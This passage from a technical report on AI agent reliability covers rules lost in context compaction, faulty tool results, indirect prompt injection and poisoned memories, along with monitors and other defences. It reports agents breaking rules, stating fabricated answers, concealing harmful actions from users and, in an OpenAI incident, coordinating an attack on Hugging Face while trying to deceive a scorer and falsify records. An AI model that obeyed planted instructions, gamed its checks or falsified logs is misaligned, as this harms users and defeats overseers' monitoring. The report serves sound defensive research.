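Salle and colleagues also compared five ways of compacting a long history. In the standard method, the working model writes a summary. The other four cleared old tool results, saved the full history to a file, removed earlier reasoning before summarising, or had a smaller model write the summary. None clearly beat the standard method. Removing the reasoning, or using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the summariser, lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but had no clear effect on Claude Opus 4.6. The study ran only a handful of tasks, twice each, so it could detect only large effects.

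The agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: it must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. The first summary of its history omitted 0.92 of these rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the instructions for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 rules on average, GPT-5.4's 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.51. Part of the rise between the first summary and the later ones may come from this difference between models, because Claude summarised its history less often and so contributed fewer of the late summaries. Omissions also accumulate within a run, because each summary draws on the one before and nothing restates a rule once it has been left out.

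The scores stayed flat because they measure the code the agent produces. An agent that has lost its notes can reread its code and see what is left to do. The rules about how to do the work were only in the context, and an agent that breaks them may score just as well.

Records of real coding sessions show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues took 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and checked whether the next summary contained them. The summaries omitted 6% of the descriptions of features to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

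Overall, these summaries kept 81% of the users' instructions. Wang and colleagues report an average of only 17% for rules that they inserted into long histories, and the gap comes partly from how they built their test. They usually stated the rule once, at the start. In the chat version, the rest of the history was more than a hundred unrelated conversations joined together, so a summarising model might have taken the rule to belong to a conversation that was over, even though the wording applied it to the whole session. One method they tested kept only the last five turns, so it was bound to lose a rule given at the start. But no method kept more than 29% of the 126 naturally occurring constraints they also examined in software tasks. The loss rate evidently varies a great deal with the model, the length of the history and the kind of instruction, so neither average will hold for every system.

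### When a lost rule leads to a violation

Salle and colleagues also tested whether agents broke the rules that their summaries had lost. They excluded runs in which the agent had broken a rule before the first compaction, which removed 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with violations. In the remaining runs, agents went on to break the rule in 0.6% of the cases in which a summary had lost it and 0.3% of those in which a summary had kept it. When a user's instruction came up again later in the real coding sessions, agents violated it 29% of the time if the summary had lost it and 19% if it had not. Chance could explain either difference.

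This is far from Chen's 38%. Every run in Chen's test ended with a request that the rule forbade, whereas in Salle's test such a situation had to arise during the agent's ordinary work, and half of the lost user instructions never came up again.

Ying and colleagues gave five models ordinary operational tasks in 1,200 simulated runs. They separately varied whether the prohibition was in the context or left out of the summary, and whether a forbidden action was available. When one was available, agents took it in 9% of runs with the prohibition in the context and in 55% of runs without it. When none was available, violations were impossible by design.

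They also checked whether compaction did harm when the rules survived it. In four kinds of task, with 100 runs in each condition, agents never crossed the boundary when they had the full history or a summary that included the prohibitions. When the summary omitted the prohibitions, agents crossed the boundary in 87% of runs. These four had been among the tasks with the most violations, and the rate over all ten tasks in the group was 62%. The researchers chose what each summary omitted, so the figures don't measure how often summarising drops a prohibition.

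A low rate of violations in daily use doesn't show that the summary kept the rules. An agent can work for days without the instruction to leave the live system alone, and the omission will matter only once changing that system looks useful.

### Putting the rules back

In the method Chen tested, the harness protects rules from being lost in summaries by storing each one separately, adding it word for word after every compaction, and checking that it is still there. This took about 47 tokens each time, less than 0.5% of a history of 10,000 tokens. Violations fell to zero in all seven models. The agents also completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history, so the reminder did not make them overcautious.

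The harness first has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues built a separate component that extracts rules from the history and attaches them to the summary. It missed some but kept over 90%, whereas a summariser specifically prompted to include them kept fewer than 40% in the chat version of the test. Chen's method requires a rule that can be quoted, so it doesn't cover unstated understandings between the user and the agent.

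A restored rule may also conflict with the rest of the summary. In one set of sessions in the inbox experiment, the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. Repeating the rule leaves that error in the context. Chen's agents may have done better because they were given a simple request that the rule clearly forbade.

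Rules also change, and a harness that keeps restoring them would enforce some that the operator has withdrawn. If it accepts changes from the conversation, it may accept false ones. When Chen added a message that falsely claimed the operator's authority to cancel the rule, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rule as one that no conversation could override lowered the rate only to 10%. Chen proposes sending genuine changes through a separate channel, outside the text that the model reads.

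### Detecting an omission

A monitor that scans incoming text for suspicious content can't detect this problem, because it is caused by a sentence missing from the summary. The statements that remain may all be accurate and harmless. Chen tested a common defence against hostile inputs, a prompt that marks outside material as untrusted. After ordinary compaction, the violation rate was 43% with the prompt and 40% with no defence.

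A monitor has to compare the context before compaction with the context after it. The simplest way is to list the rules as they arrive and look for each one in every new summary. The list must come from the original messages, because a comparison with the previous summary would miss any rule that an earlier compaction had already removed. With Anthropic's service, the operator can pause the process once the summary is written, to check it and add anything missing before the agent continues.

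The check is imperfect because a rule can survive in different words, and a language model usually has to decide whether it has. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, one judge model counted 19% of the instructions as lost and another counted 24.5%. Most of the judge's errors on the anti-cheating rules, measured against a human reader's verdicts, were cases where it wrongly counted a rule as kept. A monitor with the same tendency would miss some losses.

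*Slipstream* looks for omissions without a list of what to look for. Chen and colleagues let the agent continue on the full history while a second process writes the summary. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints that the agent used in those next steps, and whether it supports the same plan. If something is missing, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it. In tests with two fairly small models, this raised the success rate by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. The check covers only the two to four steps that the agent takes while the summary is being prepared. Those steps reveal most errors that affect the current work, but if the summary omits a rule about deleting emails, the omission will go unnoticed unless the agent deletes emails in those steps.

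Both checks require a summary that the operator can read. According to UK AISI's manual, some model providers compact a conversation into their own representation, which may not be readable text. In that case, the operator can't inspect what the compaction retained, and has to keep its own copy of the rules and add them after every compaction.

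## How tool results and other agents' messages redirect an agent

An agent can have every rule in its context and still act wrongly because of something a tool returns. Prices, error messages and web pages reach the model as tokens, just as the operator's rules do. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) traces several kinds of attack to the lack of "a reliable separation between data and instructions".

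Ordinary software can keep data and instructions apart. If a programmer marks a customer's name as data, the database will never run it as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such mechanism. Every token in the context c_t enters the same computation, and any of them can change the probabilities of the next output. Role labels help because models are trained to give a system message more weight than a tool result, but nothing enforces this learned tendency.

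A strict boundary would also make agents less useful. When an employee asks the purchasing assistant to return a faulty cartridge using the instructions on the supplier's web page, the employee wants it to follow directions from that page. The assistant has to judge which directions fall within the request, and it can judge wrongly.

### One price search with three results

In the toner order described earlier, the purchasing assistant needs a manager's approval to spend more than £500. If the catalogue search returns the true price of £95 each, the six cartridges cost £570 and the assistant asks for approval.

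If the catalogue is out of date and returns "£80 each", the assistant places a £480 order without asking. It has applied the rule correctly to an outdated price, so neither its reasoning nor its action looks wrong. The order confirmation is then added to the context for its next step, and the assistant may tell the employee that the order was within the limit. To find the error, a monitor needs the current price from another source, such as the invoice.

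The result could also contain the right price and a planted sentence saying that trade customers need no approval. An assistant that obeys the sentence calculates £570 correctly but orders without approval. Because the planted sentence changed the rule the assistant followed, a monitor can find the fault by comparing the order with the system prompt.

### When a tool returns bad data

Most bad tool results involve no attacker. A file may be missing, a database query may return half its rows, or a service may be down. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks that used files, databases and web requests, and made a chosen tool call go wrong. Each task had another route to the right answer. In 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents gave the right answer 45.6% of the time. They reported a failure or gave no answer in 37.1%, and stated a wrong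 or unsupported answer as fact in the remaining 17.3%.

Incomplete data did the most harm, with false answers in 38.3% of runs. In one case a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table without indicating that any were missing. The agent added up the rows it received and reported $32,000 as the total revenue across all rows, when the true figure was $48,750.

To check that the result's content was the cause, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only what the tool returned. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome.

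| What the tool returned | Right answer | False answer | Reported failure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, misleading data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

A search for unpaid invoices may return an empty result because there are none or because it looked in the wrong folder. An agent that assumes there are none will report that every invoice has been paid. In this test, though, empty results led to false answers only slightly more often than a clear refusal did, and with 324 runs per condition the difference could be due to chance. Some false answers also have little to do with the fault. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave them in 33% of runs even after a clear refusal, compared with 37% after misleading data.

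Error messages can mislead too. When a tool wrongly reported that something could not be found, the agents still reached the right answer by another route in 58.6% of runs and gave a false one in 11.1%. An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a true message, as the vending agents did when they tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived.

### Do agents notice?

An agent that gives a false final answer after a tool call goes wrong may have overlooked the fault, or noticed it and failed to recover. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured these two failures separately. Six models, mostly from 2025, carried out 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. In each run with a fault, one tool call went wrong once. Three of the four fault types produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. The fourth returned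 a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing.

Agents treated the tool result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded. If they raise false alarms equally often when a value is wrong, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values, since (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44.

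The false alarms make an agent's complaints less useful as a monitor. If one tool result in 20 were wrong in this way, only about one complaint in ten would concern a real fault. The measurements are approximate because a language model judged each agent's reaction from what the agent wrote. The model agreed with a human reader in 86% of cases, and an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

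Wrong values also left few traces in the simulated services. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. Often the agent had only read the value and repeated it to the user. Checking the final state of a database would miss these errors, so a monitor has to check the value when it enters the context.

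Data can also be wrong because it is old. Kraishan gives the example of a cache that returns an outdated value in the correct format. Neither study tested this separately, but like the altered values, an outdated one has nothing suspicious about its form. A timestamp would help if the harness passed it on and the agent or a monitor compared it with the current date.

Pages written by other models can also mislead an agent. Repeated rewriting can distort a text while leaving it fluent, so an agent can't judge a page's accuracy from its style. If it looks for a second page to confirm a claim, it may find one that agrees only because it repeats the same model's output, and so adds no evidence.

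### Checks on faulty results

Telling agents to be careful did little against silent faults. When Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result, they detected wrong values 59.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report missing data and never invent it. This lowered the overall rate of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, mainly in cases with explicit errors. It did not help with incomplete data, because an agent can't report missing data it hasn't noticed.

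The evidence on whether reasoning protects agents is mixed. Kaynar's agents gave false answers in 25.6% of runs when they did not write out their reasoning before each action, so reasoning seems to offer some protection. But Kraishan found that models with a separate reasoning stage reported faults 9.3 percentage points less often than versions of the same models without one. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but recovered no better. The two studies' comparisons differ, because a model without a separate reasoning stage can still write out its thoughts between tool calls. The reasoning models may also have noticed some faults without mentioning them.

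Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a separate monitor. A second model followed the run after any error, and a program checked whether the values in the final answer appeared in the tool results or followed from them. The monitor could prompt the agent to revise its work. False answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and right answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. With incomplete data, however, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The $32,000 total passes such a check because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. To catch the error, the monitor would need outside information, such as the number of rows in the full table.

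### Planted instructions

An attacker can also put instructions for the model in a tool result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with distinguishing direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, the user types the hostile instruction, while in an indirect attack, it arrives in material from a third party and the user may never see it.

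By 2025, a widely used product was vulnerable to this kind of attack. Lotfi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email make it disclose sensitive information from its context without any action by the user. Attackers can also plant text in product reviews, code comments and advertisements, and if that text enters a system's memory, it can affect later sessions.

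Attackers can also redirect an agent through tool descriptions, which the model reads to decide which tool to call. Lotfi and colleagues note that a supplier can replace a harmless description with a malicious one after the operator has approved the tool, and that many systems never check it again. A tool can also become malicious without any change to what the model reads. One email tool worked correctly for 15 releases before someone added a line of code that copied every outgoing message to an attacker. A monitor of the model's inputs would have had little chance of detecting that change.

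Dziemian and colleagues organised a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models from 2025. Across 41 scenarios, the agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user. In one scenario, where an assistant had to check for urgent emails, a successful attack made the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and omit it from an otherwise normal summary. Someone who read only the summary would not have noticed, but the tool calls showed what had happened.

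The competition gave attackers more help than they would usually have, because they could read the conversation and knew which action they needed to cause. The researchers therefore regard the attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, the rates undercount harmful attacks, because those that left a clue in the reply usually counted as failures.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

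An attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test using 1,130 attacks from a later competition by Gray Swan, the security company behind the first one. The attacks covered 28 scenarios involving harm such as data theft and unintended payments. Attackers had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, testing its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models as they were publicly available.

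With p = 3.1%, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success within 15 attempts, almost twice the measured figure for Sol. The attempts are evidently not independent, and some combinations of scenario and attack are much weaker than others. Successes were also uneven in further tests of Opus 5, where attackers had refined their methods against the scenarios, in some cases using earlier models. The table gives the results with reasoning turned on. The safeguards included classifiers that screen tool results and, in the browser test, tool calls.

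| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Operating a computer screen | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Web browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

Attacks succeed at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and in operating a screen, but the risks are different. In coding, attackers eventually succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. In the screen test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked. An operator needs to know both the rate per attempt and the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded.

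The number of attempts mattered even more for an earlier model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted a browser test in which none of the 129 scenarios proved vulnerable. If 2% of similar scenarios were vulnerable, there would still be about a 7% chance of finding none in a test of that size. The result also applies only to the attacks Anthropic tried, with its safeguards in place. The article adds that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

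Rankings also depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. Luna did best of the three in those tests but worst in the Gray Swan test that Anthropic ran, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 43.9% against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol.

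The success rate also depends on how successes are counted. *INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark, reports an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judges the outcome and 15.4% when fixed rules do.

Independent tests do not rely on developers to assess their own products. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that it funds itself, although it also carries out private evaluations for AI companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models generally did worse, so the choice of model can matter a great deal to an operator without additional screening.

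These figures alone don't give the probability that a particular company's agent will be hijacked, which also depends on how often hostile text reaches the agent, what it has permission to do, and how many attempts an attacker can make before someone notices.

### Other agents as a source of input

When agents work together, one agent's output y_t becomes another's tool result or message. The second agent usually sees the conclusion without the evidence behind it. If a sub-agent reads half a sales table and reports revenue of $32,000, the lead agent may receive only that sentence. Kaynar's check would then offer even less protection, because the false total would appear word for word in the lead agent's tool results.

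Some evidence suggests that lead agents pass such claims on. Before publishing the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic had another of its models compare a draft with the company's internal records. The review cited internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can relay sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to test multi-agent systems in future. The card gives no rate for this behaviour.

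Agents from different organisations have even less information about each other. Lotfi and colleagues describe how Agent2Agent, a widely used protocol, lets one agent assign work to another without seeing that agent's model, memory or tools. If the second agent delegates the work again, the third can identify only the agent that contacted it, not who made the original request. They also cite research on planted instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent.

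An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how far agents' messages can spread without an outside attacker. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities and intended the agents to work in isolation. Some tasks had accidentally been made impossible, and agents assigned them began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

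The board let one agent's output become the input of many others. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which others divided and passed on. METR sampled 30 agents' runs at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

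A mistaken belief spread in the same way. Agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would examine how they reached their answers and reject any obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check. One agent passed the belief on to the future coordinator, which organised much of the later work around deceiving the supposed check. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

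These messages differed from a typical prompt injection because many of the agents were already looking for a way to pass their tasks, and the board offered them plans and help. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. Screening only for commands that contradicted the system prompt could have missed many of the messages, since most of the later ones shared information and ideas.

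### What the records of the incident could show

The investigators had a copy of the messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the models' reasoning. Combining the two sources let them date the first message to 8 July and the start of the attack to 11 July, trace assignments from one agent to another, and compare what agents wrote to each other with the reasons they gave in private. Either source alone would have shown much less. Infosecurity Magazine similarly argues that investigators of company systems need to know which agent read what, and when, to establish what influenced an action.

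The records left out some communication that took place elsewhere, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of messages, so these may be slightly wrong. They could not explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July. There was also far too much material for a few people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The program that sorted messages by topic had particular trouble distinguishing attempts to deceive the scorer from attempts to tamper with records.

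In about 7% of the runs, agents made a recorded tool result differ from what had really happened. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators saw no successful changes to the original records after the fact. But skilful falsification would be harder to find, so the 7% is a minimum. A log of tool results is dependable only if the agent being monitored can't influence what goes into it.

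The records also don't establish what effect the board itself had. METR analyzed only agents that had used it, with no comparison group of agents that had received the same impossible tasks but never found the board. The messages show how the agents coordinated and what they achieved together, but not how many would have attempted an attack on their own.

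## How stored memory carries inputs into later sessions

If a system saves a user's mistaken remark or a false tool result to memory, the error can affect sessions months later in which nobody says anything false.

### From one session to another

A system with memory writes something down, stores it, retrieves it for a later request and acts on it. An error can enter at any of these steps. Suppose a manager lets the purchasing assistant place one £570 toner order in March because the office has run out.

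| Step | What happens | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing (March) | The assistant notes that the manager approved a £570 toner order | The note omits the reason for the exception |
| Storing (April) | A routine that tidies the memory merges the note with two others | The new note says that toner orders up to £600 are fine |
| Retrieving (June) | An employee asks for toner, and the software finds the note because it resembles the request | The £500 rule still applies, but the note seems more specific |
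| Acting (June) | The assistant follows the note | It orders £570 worth of toner without asking |

The June log contains an ordinary request, a correct price and a plausible note. To find the cause, an investigator has to trace the note back to sessions that ended months earlier.

### Agents that repeat their past mistakes

Some agents save their finished tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for new work. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three such agents. One wrote code to query health records, one planned a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for saving its work.

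| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed set of examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that matched the known right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Whether this helped or did harm depended on the quality of the stored output. To isolate the effect of stored errors, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its own past routes with correct ones. Its performance improved immediately. When the agent saved everything, or relied on a language model's approval to decide what to save, the gap between using its own routes and using correct ones widened as it worked through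 more tasks.

Saving only correct work closed the gap after roughly 2,000 tasks. But an operator rarely knows the right answer to every task, so the last row of the table shows what a near-perfect check could achieve.

### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Many systems save short lessons instead of full records and revise them as new experience arrives. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They selected 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 always solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same 19 fell to about 54%. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%. The solutions were the same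 in both cases, so the repeated updating must have caused the drop.

Choosing puzzles that started with a perfect score exaggerates any later fall in accuracy. Ten repeated runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles give a fairer measure. In those runs, average accuracy fell from 55.1% after the first round of updates to 38.5% after the tenth.

Zhang and colleagues found that the model sometimes grouped unlike puzzles together or dropped the conditions under which a lesson held. The toner note lost its condition in the same way. Newer models that managed their own memory also got worse after an early gain. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, but with memory it peaked at 80% and ended at 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and then to 18%. Memory can remain useful overall while it deteriorates, as with Claude Sonnet 5, which fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above the 40% it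 scored without memory.

Even small changes to details in stored memory reduce recall. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), recall of information from several sessions was 71% after a clean rewrite of the memory and 45% when details were corrupted at the highest rate. Random text had no clear effect, though results varied widely across the three histories tested.

One remedy is to store records of earlier tasks but not the guidance an agent derives from them. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) had agents derive guidance for each task from records of earlier ones. (This is a different Wang from the one who led *Lost in Context Compaction*.) Agents that discarded the guidance after use did better in all four comparisons than agents that stored it for reuse. On simulated household tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7%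 when it stored it. The rates for Qwen3-Coder-Next were 96.0% and 92.7%. However, full records take up more space than guidance, and they preserve the agent's mistakes as well as its successes.

### User profiles and agreement

Chatbots also store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, these stored profiles increased agreement with users. The profiles came from 38 students who had used a chatbot for two weeks. Five models then answered ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

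Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time without any context, and the profiles added an estimated 45 percentage points. They added 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The prompt that supplied the profile also asked the model to personalise its answer, so the profile's contents may not explain the whole increase.

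Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, show that the writing step can cause the problem. In their simulated conversations, a user expressed a misconception to an assistant. A model then answered a related multiple-choice question, with either the full conversation or only the memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. The researchers took the questions that the model had answered correctly without any context, and measured how often it now chose the user's wrong answer:

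sycophancy = P(user's wrong answer | correct answer without context)

The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 as percentages.

| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| The full conversation | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2 | 3.5 |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3 | 2.6 |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1 | 3.7 |

Mem0's memories averaged 47 tokens per moral question, so a short note was enough to change the answer. The notes often included the user's claim but not the assistant's objection. With Mem0, sycophancy on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the claim and 42.1% when it had criticised it. With Zep, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%, which suggests that Zep stored some of the objection. When the user accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

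The same mechanism can improve answers. When the user had been right, memories corrected 72 to 87% of the models' initial wrong answers to moral questions. The systems seem to pass on what the user said, whether or not it is true.

The moral questions came from a collection that excluded controversial norms, so the models were abandoning widely accepted answers. This weakens the argument that a model should respect a user's stored moral views, although such deference may partly explain why the effect was much smaller for science.

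Using full conversations instead of extracted notes doesn't always solve the problem. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy on factual questions fell from 49.1% without memory to 30.6% with the full earlier dialogue. Memory can also change a chatbot's tone. Replies in *OP-Bench* (2026) contained more deferential and agreeing phrases when the model had memory.

### Hostile notes that look like preferences

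An attacker who gets a false note into an agent's memory may not need to do anything more. The hostile text first arrives in a web page or a tool result, but in later sessions the agent reads it as something it already knows. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such notes can remain dormant until a later session.

In the paper's own tests without a defence, hostile memories achieved the attacker's aim in 20 to 77% of tasks, depending on the attack and the benchmark. Dormant memories had the highest rate, 77% on one benchmark, but succeeded in only 23% and 36% of tasks on the other two. The tests began with the hostile memories already stored, so they measure how often agents act on such memories, not how often systems save them or how long they last.

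Even if an agent acts on a harmful note at a modest rate, the risk becomes serious when the note stays in memory. Suppose the agent retrieves the note in one session in ten and acts on it in 23% of those sessions, which makes the risk 2.3% per session. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action within 30 sessions is about 50%.

Harmful memories are hard to find by reading them. The same wording, such as "this office prefers to order toner without extra confirmation", could come from a manager, an employee who misunderstood the rule, or an attacker. Pan and colleagues give the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories. A harmless one looked suspicious by several statistical measures, while a routine-looking one contained an attacker's payment address. The agent used that address, leaked the user's credentials and reported a successful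 booking.

### How DriftGuard looks for the responsible memory

Pan and colleagues built DriftGuard, a monitor that assesses a memory by its effect on the agent. They use "memory drift" to mean any harmful diversion of the agent caused by a memory, even if it is sudden.

To create training examples, they stop a recorded task just before an action and continue it twice from the same point. One run uses the original memories. In the other, a language model has rewritten one memory to remove suspected harmful instructions while keeping its useful content. The researchers then check for four differences:

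- The agent's next action changes.
- An attack that succeeded in the original run now fails.
- A breach of the rules in the original run no longer occurs.
- A task that failed in the original run now succeeds.

Each comparison is repeated three times, and the majority result is taken for each difference. If only the rewritten memory differs between the two runs, that memory is the likely cause of any consistent change.

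Testing every memory this way takes too long while a user waits, so Pan and colleagues train a smaller model to predict the four results from the request, the history so far and the retrieved memories. A memory's risk score is the highest of its four predicted probabilities. If the score reaches a threshold, DriftGuard has the memory rewritten before the agent acts.

The researchers tested detection on three sets of poisoned-memory tasks, with agents running on three models. At a false positive rate of 10%, DriftGuard caught between 48% and 73% of the memories that caused drift. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples and asked to do the same job, caught between 33% and 56%. The table converts DriftGuard's rates for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna into approximate numbers per 1,000 memories.

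| Test set | Memories that caused drift | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA (health records) | 64 | 43 | 21 | 94 |
| AgentPoison (driving) | 106 | 77 | 29 | 89 |
| MPBench (several kinds of agent) | 41 | 23 | 18 | 96 |

False alarms outnumber correct ones on all three sets. Harmful memories are probably much rarer in ordinary use. If one memory in 1,000 caused drift and the MPBench rates still held, only about one alarm in 180 would be correct.

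DriftGuard rewrites a flagged memory and tries to keep its useful content, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the system deleted the memory. In live tests on three other benchmarks, DriftGuard lowered the attack success rate to between 3% and 6% and added about 1.5 seconds per task. These tests used very low thresholds, between 0.03 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so DriftGuard rewrote even slightly suspicious memories. With the threshold lowered almost to zero, it rewrote nearly every memory, and the agents' success on their tasks collapsed.

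The method changes one memory at a time. If two notes contain the same false payment address, rewriting only one may leave the attack intact, so both can appear harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their training examples don't capture such interactions.

The examples also exclude cases in which the rewrite failed to separate the harmful part from the useful part. Memories that closely resemble ordinary preferences may have been excluded more often than others, so the published detection rates may overstate how often such memories are caught. An honest but mistaken lesson could also go undetected, since it may contain nothing that the rewriting model would flag as suspicious. The tests covered agents that use tools, so they don't show whether DriftGuard would detect a profile that makes a chatbot too agreeable.

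### Expiry, labels, review and rollback

An expiry date limits how long a bad memory can do harm. The closest evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who deleted records that their agents had rarely retrieved over a set period. This shrank the memories by 60 to 85% and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points.

However, this rule would keep a harmful note that the agent retrieves every day. An expiry date would eventually remove the note, but could also remove a spending limit that still applies. Deleting records that have led to poor results is more direct, but it requires a reliable way to judge those results. When Xiong and colleagues judged them against known correct answers, deletion raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged them instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

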